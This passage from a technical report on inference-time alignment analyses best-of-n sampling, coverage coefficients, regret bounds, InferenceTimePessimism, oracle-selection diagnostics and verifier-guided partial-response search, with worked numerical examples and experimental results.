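| 0.01 (same as the base policy) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 50 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 |

A policy that gives ten times as many good responses as the base policy has a coefficient of only 1.8, but one that is always right has a coefficient of 100.

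For pass-or-fail tasks, *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) proves that the smallest coverage coefficient of any policy that is always correct is the average of $1/\sigma$ over prompts, where $\sigma$ is the chance that a single draw is correct. The policy that attains this minimum keeps the base policy's correct responses in their existing proportions and drops the rest. A prompt that the model gets right once in a thousand tries corresponds to a coefficient of 1,000.

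The hardest prompts dominate this average. For the two-problem datasets compared earlier, the average is 10 when both problems have $\sigma$ = 0.1, but about 503 when one has $\sigma$ = 0.199 and the other has $\sigma$ = 0.001.

### A floor that more draws cannot lower

A reward model that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about rare responses. The coverage coefficient limits how wrong it can be on the responses of a comparison policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

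$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_c}\big|r-r^\star\big|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,\big|r-r^\star\big|\right]\le\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

In the two-response example, suppose the true rewards are 1 and 0 and the reward model scores both responses 0. Its mean squared error is 0.01, because 99% of draws get the right score. For the comparison policy that is always right, $C$ = 100 and $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ = 1, which is the size of the error on the good response. This reward model would look accurate in a test on ordinary samples, but it cannot distinguish the good response from the bad one.

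Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this problem entirely. For any algorithm, and any value of $C$ from 16 up to the largest that the base policy allows, there is a case with coverage coefficient at most $C$ and reward-model error at most $\varepsilon^2$ in which

$$\text{regret}\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

With $\varepsilon^2$ = 0.0001, this floor is 0.01 at $C$ = 16 and 0.079 at $C$ = 1,000.

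The proof gives every response a score of zero and chooses the true reward only after fixing the algorithm. If the algorithm moves far from the base policy, the proof uses a true reward that penalises the responses the algorithm favours, so the base policy would have done better. If the algorithm stays close to the base policy, the proof uses a true reward that favours rarely drawn responses, so a comparison policy that concentrates on those does better. The scores are identical in both cases, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

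This argument holds for any number of draws and doesn't rely on the restriction to sampling. The floor comes from information missing from the reward model, so it would apply equally to an algorithm that could read the weights of both models. If a reward model scores everything zero, reading its weights provides no more information. The floor is also a worst case, and Huang and colleagues note that their bounds may be too pessimistic because mean squared error may not be the tightest measure of a reward model's mistakes.

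Submitting several answers helps somewhat. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) studies systems that can submit $k$ answers and are scored on the best one. It proves that, if $C$ is at least $2k$, the worst-case regret is at least of order $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2/k}$, plus another error term that does not shrink with $k$. Submitting four answers instead of one halves the first term, which comes from the squared error.

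### What best-of-n can guarantee

For best-of-n, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret. With constants and logarithms dropped, it is

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\frac{C}{n}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

The full theorem also requires n to be at least a constant times $C\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

The term $C/n$ is the loss from having too few candidates. By Markov's inequality, at most a fraction $C/n$ of the comparison policy's responses are more than $n$ times as likely under that policy as under the base policy. Drawing $n$ candidates cannot reliably produce those responses, and missing one loses at most 1 in reward. For the remaining responses, $n$ draws are roughly enough to imitate the comparison policy by *rejection sampling*, which draws from the base policy and randomly discards responses so that the rest follow the desired distribution. Best-of-n picks the candidate with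 the highest reward-model score, so it scores at least as high as this imitation does with the same candidates.

The term $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$ accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it is under the base model, so the mean squared error on its outputs is at most $n\varepsilon^2$ and the average error is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

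Increasing n lowers $C/n$ and raises $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting the derivative of their sum to zero shows that the sum is smallest at $n = (2C/\varepsilon)^{2/3}$. The next table shows the bound for $\varepsilon^2$ = 0.0001.

| n | Bound at C = 10 | Bound at C = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.24 | 15.7 |
| 159 | 0.19 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 1.3 |
| 3,420 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

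At $C$ = 10, the bound is lowest at 159 draws. At $C$ = 1,000, it is lowest at about 3,400 draws, where it is still 0.88, which is nearly worthless when rewards run from 0 to 1. These figures leave out constants, so they don't predict actual regret, but they show how the guarantee changes with $C$. With a weaker base policy, finding a good response takes more draws, and the extra draws make a serious reward-model error more likely.

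At the best n, the regret bound for best-of-n is proportional to $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, which is worse than the floor of $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ whenever $C\varepsilon^2$ is below 1. If the reward model's typical error $\varepsilon$ falls tenfold, the floor also falls tenfold, but the best-of-n bound falls by a factor of only 4.6. A sharper proof would not close this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases with small coverage coefficients in which best-of-n has a regret of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ or more at every n.

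Best-of-n has a stronger guarantee when no single response has a very large ratio. Let $C_\infty$ be the largest ratio of comparison-policy to base-policy probability for any response. This stricter condition is called *uniform coverage*, and for n of at least $C_\infty$ it gives

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;e^{-n/C_\infty}+\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

When n is $C_\infty$ times a logarithmic factor, the regret has the same form as the lower bound, up to a logarithmic factor and with $C_\infty$ replacing $C$.

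Pass-or-fail tasks are the favourable case. Keeping only the base policy's correct responses makes each one exactly $1/\sigma$ times as likely, so $C_\infty=C=1/\sigma$. The term $e^{-n\sigma}$ is then close to $(1-\sigma)^n$, the chance that all n draws are wrong. With $\varepsilon^2$ = 0.0001 again, the bound for $\sigma$ = 0.1 falls to 0.08 at about 50 draws. For $\sigma$ = 0.001, its minimum is 0.58, at about 2,250 draws.

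When quality is a matter of degree, the largest ratio, $C_\infty$, can be far above the average, $C$. In the two-response example, the policy that gives the good response 10% of the time has $C$ = 1.8 but $C_\infty$ = 10. Huang and colleagues point out that $C_\infty$ can be exponentially large while $C$ stays small for softmax policies, which are built from exponentials.

### InferenceTimePessimism

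In best-of-n, the number n controls both how widely the method searches and how far it trusts the reward model. Huang and colleagues separate these in an algorithm they call *InferenceTimePessimism*. Its target is the policy that maximises the average reward-model score minus a penalty on its own coverage coefficient $C_\pi$:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,(C_\pi-1)$$

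The penalty is $\beta$ times the $\chi^2$-divergence, which plays the part that the KL divergence plays in the usual objective. The solution multiplies each response's base probability by the weight

$$w(y)=\max\left(0,\;\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the new probabilities sum to one. Responses that score below $\lambda$ get no probability, and above $\lambda$ the weight rises in a straight line.

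The algorithm samples approximately from this policy as follows:

1. Draw n responses from the base policy and score them.
2. Find the $\lambda$ at which the average weight of the n responses is 1.
3. Compute $M=(1-\lambda)/\beta$, the weight of a response with the highest possible score.
4. Draw n more responses. Go through them in order, accepting each with probability $w(y)/M$, and return the first one accepted.
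5. If none passes, return one further draw from the base policy.

For four responses with scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and $\beta$ = 0.2, the right threshold is $\lambda$ = 0.4, which gives M = 3. For simplicity, the algorithm in this example reuses the same four responses in step 4, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

| Score | Weight | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5 | 83% |
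| 0.6 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% |

Best-of-4 would always return the highest-scoring response. InferenceTimePessimism is also most likely to return that response, but it gives the next two some chance in case the top score is wrong.

The largest weight is roughly $1/\beta$ however many responses the algorithm draws, so extra draws don't push the algorithm further towards the reward model's errors. The linear weights also reduce the number of draws rejection sampling needs. At $\beta$ = 0.1, no weight can exceed 11. The reward-tilted distribution, however, can make a response about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times as likely as it is under the base model, and rejection sampling would then need a comparable number of draws.

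If n is at least about $1/\beta$, ignoring logarithms, the guarantee is

$$\text{regret}\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}+\beta\,C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

A large $\beta$ makes good but rare responses less likely to be output (the $\beta C$ term), while a small $\beta$ lets in more reward-model error (the $\varepsilon^2/\beta$ term). Setting $\beta=\sqrt{\varepsilon^2/C}$ makes all three terms equal, so the regret matches the floor up to a constant. This choice of $\beta$ requires about $\sqrt{C/\varepsilon^2}$ draws, or 316 at $C$ = 10 and 3,160 at $C$ = 1,000 when $\varepsilon^2$ = 0.0001.

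With constants dropped, the three terms add up to 0.095 at $C$ = 10, half the best-of-n figure. At $C$ = 1,000 they total 0.95, slightly more than the 0.88 for best-of-n, and neither guarantee is very useful. InferenceTimePessimism has a clear theoretical advantage only when the reward model is accurate relative to the coverage coefficient. In practice, users don't know $C$ or $\varepsilon$ exactly, so they would also have to tune $\beta$ by trial.

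A better algorithm could not greatly reduce the number of draws needed in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any n up to about $1/\varepsilon$, there is a problem with a small coverage coefficient on which every algorithm limited to n draws has a regret of at least order $1/n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, reducing the worst-case regret to $\varepsilon$ therefore takes on the order of 100 draws. The result depends on restricting algorithms to sampling and scoring.

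In experiments by Huang and colleagues, InferenceTimePessimism tended to have higher average accuracy than best-of-n, although many of the differences were not statistically significant. They gave both methods 8,192 draws per question and chose the best $\beta$, but did not tune n. With Mistral-7B as the base model and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 12% relative to a single draw, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 4%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy on the same task and base model by 64% and InferenceTimePessimism by 53%, but with Phi-3-Mini on harder mathematics problems the gains were 22% and 27%. They report that the two methods perform similarly once n is tuned, and attribute this to the pass-or-fail rewards in their tests, for which their theory predicts that best-of-n is close to optimal.

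### Judging by win rate instead

Adam Block, who co-wrote that analysis, came to a more favourable view of best-of-n with Ved Sriraman in March 2026. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, they object to how the earlier work measures success and error. Mean squared error depends on the scale of the scores, but that scale doesn't affect which response best-of-n picks. Reward models also usually learn from pairwise comparisons, so there may be no true numerical reward from which to compute a squared error.

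Sriraman and Block therefore measure performance by the win rate against a fresh draw from the base policy, counting a tie as half a win, instead of by the average true reward. They measure the reward model's error by the *pairwise error* $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, which is essentially the chance that the reward model and the true reward rank two base-policy draws differently.

They also replace the coverage coefficient with a quantity that depends on a cap M:

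$$\mathcal{E}_M=\sum_y\max\big(0,\;\pi_c(y\mid x)-M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

This is the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds M times the base probability. In the two-response example, with a comparison policy that is always right, it is 0.92 at M = 8, 0.36 at M = 64 and zero from M = 100 onwards.

With constants and logarithms dropped, Sriraman and Block show that the win-rate regret of best-of-n is at most

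$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_n .$$

They also show that, for any algorithm in the framework, the regret in some cases is at least of order $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\mathcal{E}_M$ at the best possible M. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n is therefore optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is a reasonable idealisation for long responses.

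Even an optimal method can perform poorly, however. On a pass-or-fail prompt, with a comparison policy that keeps only the correct responses, the bound is $n\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+1-n\sigma$ for n up to $1/\sigma$. It improves with more draws only if the pairwise error is smaller than $\sigma$. With a reward model that misorders one pair in a thousand, the bound falls to 0.1 at n = 100 if the base policy is right once in a hundred tries, but it is useless at every n if the policy is right once in ten thousand.

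The guarantee can weaken further when the win rate is measured against an opponent other than the base model. Sriraman and Block's bound on the loss from reward-model mistakes then grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability to the base model's for any response. L can be very large if the opponent is much stronger than the base model.

### Why the two results are compatible

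The three-response model used earlier to compare best-of-4 with tilting shows how both analyses can be right. The win rates below follow by arithmetic.

| | Average reward | Win rate against one base-policy draw |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | 0.239 | 72% |
| Reward-tilted | 0.318 | 67% |

Best-of-4 wins more often because it favours response B, which counts as a full win over the common response A despite being only slightly better. Tilting returns C more often, but only average reward reflects how much better C is. Sriraman and Block explain that the earlier lower bounds rely on rare responses that contribute a lot to average reward but hardly affect the win rate.

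The assumptions about the reward model also differ, and neither implies the other. A reward model that multiplies every true reward by ten has no pairwise error but can have a large squared error. Conversely, if many responses are almost equally good, tiny errors in their scores can change their order while the squared error stays close to zero.

The disagreement disappears for pass-or-fail rewards, because the win rate then equals one half plus half the improvement in success rate over the base policy, so win rate and average reward rank policies identically. In both analyses, well-tuned best-of-n is close to optimal in this case. For graded quality, win rate is the natural measure if people will judge the system by comparing pairs of answers. Average reward is more informative if a rare excellent answer is worth far more than a slightly better ordinary one, provided that the reward scale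 is meaningful.

Best-of-n can still exploit the reward model's errors under the win-rate measure if n is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simple variant that prevents this by drawing n responses, keeping the top $n/M$ by score and returning one of those at random. With M = 8, the user gets a random response from the top 8 of 64 draws, or from the top 80 of 640. The regret is at most of order $\mathcal{E}_M+M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+1/n$, so extra draws no longer increase the harm from reward-model mistakes. In some cases InferenceTimePessimism does arbitrarily worse than this variant on win rate. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where users don't need this protection.

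The protection doesn't make rare responses easier to get. With M = 8, the variant makes a response at most about eight times as likely as under the base policy, even with a million draws. InferenceTimePessimism has a similar cap of roughly $1/\beta$. A user can raise either cap to reach rarer responses, but that brings back the risk from reward-model errors and requires more draws.

### What other kinds of access can change

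A perfect reward model would not remove the need for many draws. Sriraman and Block prove that for any M of at least 2, there are cases where the comparison policy makes no response more than M times as likely as the base policy does, yet every algorithm in the framework needs about M draws to come close to the comparison policy. For a pass-or-fail prompt, M is $1/\sigma$, which matches the number of draws calculated from the hit probability.

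A method that needs far fewer draws on such prompts must use something the framework excludes, such as judgements of partial responses. Suppose a checker immediately recognises any failed step in the earlier 100-step solution, where each step succeeds with probability 0.9. Redrawing only the failed steps then takes about 111 step attempts on average, little more than the length of one solution, instead of about 113,000 complete solutions.

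Real checkers are much less reliable. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to estimate the value of unfinished outputs from the rewards their completions earn, and uses it to accept or reject each generation step. On a diffusion language model with a fixed prompt, this method matched best-of-n with 20% to 40% fewer queries. The value estimates come from outputs the base policy has produced, so they contain little information about good responses that the policy almost never produces.

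A method can also edit a draft that is nearly right, take proposals from a stronger model, or follow the reward model's gradient towards text that the base policy rarely generates. These approaches can reduce the number of draws, but they don't remove the lower bound of $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$. In the cases that Huang and colleagues construct to prove this bound, every response scores zero, so the gradient is also zero. And when a method reaches responses that the base policy rarely draws, a low average error on ordinary samples is little evidence that the reward model scores those responses correctly.

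## Telling a shortage of good candidates from a faulty reward model

When best-of-n returns a wrong answer, either the base policy produced no correct candidate or the reward model scored a wrong candidate above a correct one. Final accuracy alone doesn't show which happened. Drawing more candidates or using a better base policy can fix a shortage of correct candidates, but if the reward model is faulty, drawing more may make the results worse.

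### The oracle-selection test

The two failures can be separated by replacing the reward model with an *oracle*, an imaginary selector that picks a correct candidate whenever there is one. Oracle accuracy is the share of prompts with at least one correct candidate, which is pass@n. Comparing it with the accuracy of the responses actually selected splits the errors exactly:

$$1-A_{\text{selected}}=\underbrace{(1-A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{no correct candidate}}+\underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{selected}})}_{\text{correct candidate passed over}}$$

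Here are two invented systems, each drawing 16 candidates per prompt.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one response | 30% | 30% |
| Oracle accuracy | 44% | 86% |
| Selected accuracy | 40% | 40% |
| Errors with no correct candidate | 56% | 14% |
| Errors with a correct candidate passed over | 4% | 46% |

A perfect reward model would raise System A's accuracy by only 4 points, but it would more than double System B's.

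It also helps to record single-response accuracy, which is the accuracy expected from picking one of the n candidates at random. A selector that scores lower is doing worse than chance.

The test needs known answers, so developers can run it on a benchmark but not on live requests. It can also overstate the base policy's ability when the right answer is easy to guess. On a four-option question, 16 random guesses include the right option 99% of the time.

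Kashaniyan and Jannesari ran this test on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Their system drew up to 16 or 32 candidates per problem and chose an answer using the model's confidence and the agreement between candidates, without a reward model.

| Model | Maximum draws | Selected accuracy | Oracle accuracy | No correct candidate | Correct candidate passed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
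| Phi-3-medium | 16 | 94.6% | 98.0% | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-medium | 32 | 94.8% | 98.6% | 1.4% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 16 | 57.1% | 82.0% | 18.0% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32 | 64.5% | 88.7% | 11.3% | 24.2% |

Although Qwen2.5-1.5B is the weaker model, most of its errors come from selection. Raising the limit from 16 to 32 draws reduced the share of problems with no correct candidate by almost 7 points, which accounts for nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The share of problems where the selector missed a correct candidate hardly changed. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the system also adjusted its decoding settings to the number of draws.

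### Why accuracy can fall as n grows

Drawing more candidates can't lower the chance of picking a correct one if the selector is perfect, since the correct candidates already drawn stay in the set, but it can if the reward model is faulty. In a hypothetical example, 60% of the responses to a prompt are correct and score 1, 38% are plainly wrong and score 0, and 2% are wrong but convincing and score 2. Best-of-n succeeds if it draws at least one correct response and no convincing wrong one, which has probability $0.98^n-0.38^n$.

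| n | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected accuracy | 60% | 82% | 90% | 85% | 27% | 0.6% |
| Oracle accuracy | 60% | 84% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Average score | 0.64 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.73 | 1.99 |

This reward model would do well in an ordinary test, because it ranks a random correct response above a random wrong one 95% of the time. At n = 256, however, the candidates almost always include one of the rare responses that it scores too highly. The average score of the selected response still rises with n, because adding candidates cannot lower the highest score. A rise in reward-model score without a rise in true reward is called *reward hacking*.

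Huang and colleagues observed this pattern on GSM8K with OASST, a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For several base policies, as n increased, accuracy first rose above that of a single response and then fell, while the average score kept rising. They also prove, by constructing examples, that the regret of best-of-n can grow with $\sqrt{n}$, as the reward-error term in their regret bound allows.

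*Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* reports the same pattern with newer base models. The experiments used 512 stored responses to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test prompts from Gemma-2-2B-IT, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B. With a 1.4-billion-parameter version of OASST as the reward model, accuracy peaked and then fell for all three as n rose. A shortage of candidates cannot cause such a fall, so the fall shows that the reward model is at fault, even if oracle accuracy has not been measured.

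### Estimating the best n

The score rises with n whether or not accuracy does, so choosing n requires some information about true reward. With an answer key, a developer can sample many responses per prompt and measure accuracy at each n directly. In deployment, the true reward may be a user's rating, available for only one response per prompt. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* gives a method for this situation that uses one rated response per prompt and a pool of further, unrated responses from the same model. It doesn't require the responses' probabilities, so it works with models available only through an API.

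The method weights each rating by how much more likely best-of-n is than the base policy to return that response. This weight is roughly the factor $nF^{n-1}$ from earlier, where $F$ is the share of base-policy draws that score no higher than the rated response. The method estimates $F$ from the pool of unrated responses.

| Share of draws scoring no higher ($F$) | Weight at n = 8 | Weight at n = 64 |
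|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | practically 0 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 0.08 |
| 99% | 7.5 | 34 |

The average of the weighted ratings estimates the true reward of best-of-n. At n = 64, this estimate is noisy because it depends almost entirely on the few prompts whose rated response happened to score near the top.

To reduce the noise, the method also uses a model $\hat\mu$ that predicts the rating of any response. For K prompts, the estimate is

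$$\hat V_n=\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[\hat v_{i,n}+\hat w_{i,n}\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat v_{i,n}$ is the average predicted rating of the best-of-n winner over all groups of n responses in the pool, $\hat w_{i,n}$ is the estimated weight, and $y_i$ is the actual rating of response $a_i$ to prompt $x_i$. The weighted difference between actual and predicted ratings corrects the predictions, so the estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor. The same pool serves for every value of n.

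In a synthetic test with 4,096 prompts and a deliberately flawed predictor, estimating the value of best-of-256 from the predictions alone gave an error of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The corrected estimate's error averaged 0.003 over many repetitions because overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled. A single corrected estimate could still be far off, since the 95% confidence interval was 0.46 wide at n = 256, compared with 0.05 at n = 8.

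The simplest rule is to choose the n with the highest estimate. This risks repeating best-of-n's own mistake, since the highest of several noisy estimates may be high only by luck. A more cautious rule, *Safe Improvement*, calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain over a single response for every n under consideration, with a chosen limit on the chance that any of the bounds is wrong. It then picks the n with the highest bound, or n = 1 if no bound is above zero. With enough data, the chance of doing worse than a single response is at most that limit.

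In the GSM8K test with Qwen3.5-4B and OASST, always drawing 256 responses and choosing n from the predictions alone both often did worse than drawing one response. Both rules based on the corrected estimate did much better, and Safe Improvement made the fewest harmful choices. But both rules use the same n for every prompt, even though the best n for a prompt depends on how often the model gets it right.

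### Best-of-n on MATH

Yuan and colleagues tested best-of-n with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 200 problems from GSM8K and 200 from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. They used the same 3-billion-parameter reward model for both.

| | One response | Best-of-8 | Best-of-32 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, average score | −1.44 | −1.22 | 0.47 | 1.78 |
| GSM8K, accuracy | 32.0% | 42.5% | 46.0% | 57.0% |
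| MATH, average score | 6.19 | 4.84 | 6.49 | 7.41 |
| MATH, accuracy | 27.5% | 19.5% | 15.5% | 16.0% |

Going from 8 to 64 draws raises the average score by about 3.0 on GSM8K and 2.6 on MATH. Accuracy rises by 14.5 points on GSM8K but falls by 3.5 on MATH. The fall is 7 problems out of 200 and could be chance, so the stronger evidence is that accuracy on MATH does not improve with eight times as many draws.

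Yuan and colleagues don't report oracle accuracy (pass@n), but Bay and Yearick's figures for the same model on MATH-500, 27% at one draw and 88% at 256, allow a reasonable estimate. Each extra draw adds less to pass@n than the one before, so pass@64 must be above the 42% given by a straight line between those two points. A power law through the same points gives about 80%. Best-of-64 returned a correct answer on only 16% of problems, so unless the two groups sampled very differently, the reward model failed to select a correct candidate on many problems that had one.

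Some of the drop from 27.5% with a single response to 19.5% with best-of-8 may come from worse candidates. On MATH, single responses averaged a higher score than best-of-8, 6.19 against 4.84. The best of eight draws should on average score at least as high as one draw from the same distribution, so the single responses probably came from different decoding settings, such as always taking the most likely token. The paper reports a smaller anomaly of the same kind on AdvBench with this model and on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with an 8-billion-parameter model.

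On MATH, best-of-64 had a higher average reward than single responses but solved fewer problems. The main problem there is selection, not the difficulty of reaching high-reward responses that Yuan and colleagues see in their reasoning results, so this result is poor evidence for their claim about weak base policies and small candidate sets. The GSM8K results show that the same reward model can be useful on easier problems, so a developer should run the oracle test separately for each task.

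### Changing how the response is chosen

Kashaniyan and Jannesari also report that best-of-3 and best-of-5 were less accurate than a single response in all six combinations of two models and three datasets. With Phi-3-mini on MATH, accuracy fell from 45.1% for one response to 33.5% for best-of-3 and 26.1% for best-of-5. They blame the selector but don't say which one they used for these results. Choosing at random would have kept accuracy near 45%, so the selector must have favoured wrong answers, unless the runs differed in some other way. The exact figures need caution, because another of their tables gives Phi-3-mini a single-response accuracy of 72.5% on GSM8K, compared with 60.1% here.

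Their comparison of named selectors is more informative, because it keeps the number of draws at 8.

| Selector, with Phi-3-mini | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty only | 60.7% | 45.0% |
| Self-certainty with Borda voting | 71.7% | 58.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.5% | 57.4% |

Self-certainty is a confidence score calculated from the model's token probabilities. Choosing a response by self-certainty alone did no better than generating a single response. Borda voting, which the adaptive method also uses, ranks the candidates by self-certainty and gives each one's final answer points according to its rank. For example, if four candidates for "What is 17 × 24?" answer 418, 408, 408 and 398, from most to least confident, their answers get 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The correct answer, 408, wins with 5 points, even though the most confident candidate answered 418.

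Voting avoids the errors of a reward model, but it works only if the correct answer is common among the candidates. If the base policy produces the correct answer once in 64 draws and the same wrong answer 20 times, voting selects the wrong answer. A weak base policy therefore needs a selector that can recognise a rare correct answer, and reward models are least reliable at this.

Another approach is to keep the reward model but follow it less strictly, as soft best-of-n and the exponential-noise rule of Liu and colleagues, both described earlier, do. Soft best-of-n is equivalent to adding noise from a Gumbel distribution to every $r_i/\beta$ and choosing the response with the highest total, so the two rules differ only in the kind of noise. The table applies both rules, with $\beta$ = 1, to the four scored responses from the start of the report.

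| Response | Score | Best-of-4 | Soft best-of-4 | Exponential noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 408 (correct) | 1.9 | 100% | 54% | 62% |
| 418 | 1.4 | 0% | 33% | 28% |
| 400 | 0.3 | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| 398 | −1.2 | 0% | 2% | 2% |

Here the reward model is right, and softening the choice makes the result worse. If the scores for 408 and 418 were swapped, ordinary best-of-4 would always return the wrong answer, while the softened rules would return the right one 33% and 28% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that exponential noise always gives an average reward-model score at least as high as the soft rule at the same $\beta$. This helps only if the scores are trustworthy, and Liu and colleagues warn that approaching the reward-tilted distribution faster does not necessarily improve true reward.

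Softening prevents the collapse at large n. In the example with the convincing wrong answers, both softened rules approach the reward-tilted distribution as n grows. With $\beta$ = 1, their accuracy settles at 76%, while ordinary best-of-n's accuracy falls towards zero. No other value of $\beta$ brings the limit above 77%. Ordinary best-of-n reaches 90% at n = 4, so it would do better here if the developer could find a suitable n.

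The softened rules, voting and a better reward model cannot help when none of the candidates is correct. In the Qwen2.5-1.5B run with up to 32 draws, this was the case for 11.3% of problems, which no selection rule could have solved from those draws.

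## Selecting between partial responses

Best-of-n scores only finished responses, so one early mistake can waste everything generated after it. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps, the base policy gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step spoils the answer. A complete response is then correct once in $2^{20}$ draws, or about a million. With a checker that catches every wrong step immediately, as in the earlier 100-step example, each step takes two draws on average. The whole solution then takes about 40 step draws, compared with about 21 million when sampling complete responses.

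*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version, using a generator that writes random bits, where the only acceptable string is D zeros. Sampling complete strings takes $2^D D$ calls to the generator on average, while checking after every bit takes $2D$. The checking is done by a *process verifier*, a model or program that judges unfinished responses. The proof assumes a perfect verifier, which accepts a partial response exactly when some continuation of it would be acceptable.

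The advantage is just as large when both methods generate the same number of steps. Best-of-8 generates 160 steps and includes a correct solution 0.0008% of the time. Drawing 8 candidates for each step and keeping a correct one also takes 160 steps, but succeeds with probability $(1-2^{-8})^{20}$, or about 92%.

Checking less often takes more draws, because all the steps between two checks must come out right together.

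| Steps between checks | Average number of checks | Average number of steps drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 128 | 640 |
| 10 | 2,048 | 20,480 |
| 20 (complete responses) | 1,048,576 | 20,971,520 |

### Four ways to search

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, score every token. Their method, Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, takes the k most likely next tokens and gives each token $v$ the score

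$$s(v)=\mathrm{LM}(v\mid x,y)+w\,r(x,\,y\circ v),$$

where $y$ is the response so far, $y\circ v$ is the same text with the token added, and LM is the language model's own score for the token. The greedy version appends the highest-scoring token and repeats. With w = 1.5, a token with a model score of −0.9 and a reward of 0.7 totals 0.15, which beats a likelier token with a model score of −0.5 and a reward of 0.2.

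Khanov and colleagues tested the method on a fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with k = 10 and responses of up to 128 tokens. The language model writes only one response, but this can require as many as 1,280 reward-model evaluations. Average reward was 19.6% higher than with greedy decoding, as measured by the same reward model that guided the search. In a more independent test, GPT-4 rated the guided response at least as good as the greedy one in 64% of comparisons. Raising w increased average reward only up to a point. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large weight favours short-term reward at the expense of the whole response.

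*Chunk-level beam search* selects less often. In each round, the model writes K continuations of L tokens for each of W partial responses, and the method keeps the best W of the WK results. *Weak-to-Strong Search* (2024) scored the results by comparing their log-probabilities under a tuned model and its untuned version. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) and *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describe versions that use a reward model. If a chunk is as long as the response, the method reduces to best-of-n with n = WK. With shorter chunks, it generates the same number of tokens but calls the reward model more often.

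Fixed-length chunks can end in the middle of a thought, where a reward model's score means little. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, therefore end a segment when the language model becomes uncertain about the next token, which tends to happen at the start of a new idea. Their method, CARDS, draws one segment at a time and accepts it with probability

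$$\min\left(1,\;\exp\frac{r(x,y)-\tau(t)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $y$ now includes the new segment and $t$ is its length in tokens. The threshold $\tau(t)$ rises in a straight line from slightly above the reward model's score for the prompt alone to a chosen final target. At a threshold of 1 and $\beta$ = 0.5, a segment that brings the score to 0.5 passes 37% of the time, and one that brings it to −0.5 passes 5% of the time. After a rejection, the model redraws only that segment. Li and colleagues report about 70% less decoding time than earlier methods of this kind.

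*Sequential Monte Carlo* extends K partial responses in parallel. At intervals it gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with the improvement in its score, then draws K new partial responses from the old ones in proportion to those weights. If four partial responses have weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first gets two copies on average, the second gets one, and the others get half a copy each. Beam search would discard the weakest, but here they may survive. Madhow and colleagues point out that every generation step takes K times as much computation, and that existing guarantees for such methods require K to grow without limit.

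The costs below are for a response of m tokens.

| Method | What it draws | What it scores | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | n complete responses | Each complete response | nm tokens, n reward calls |
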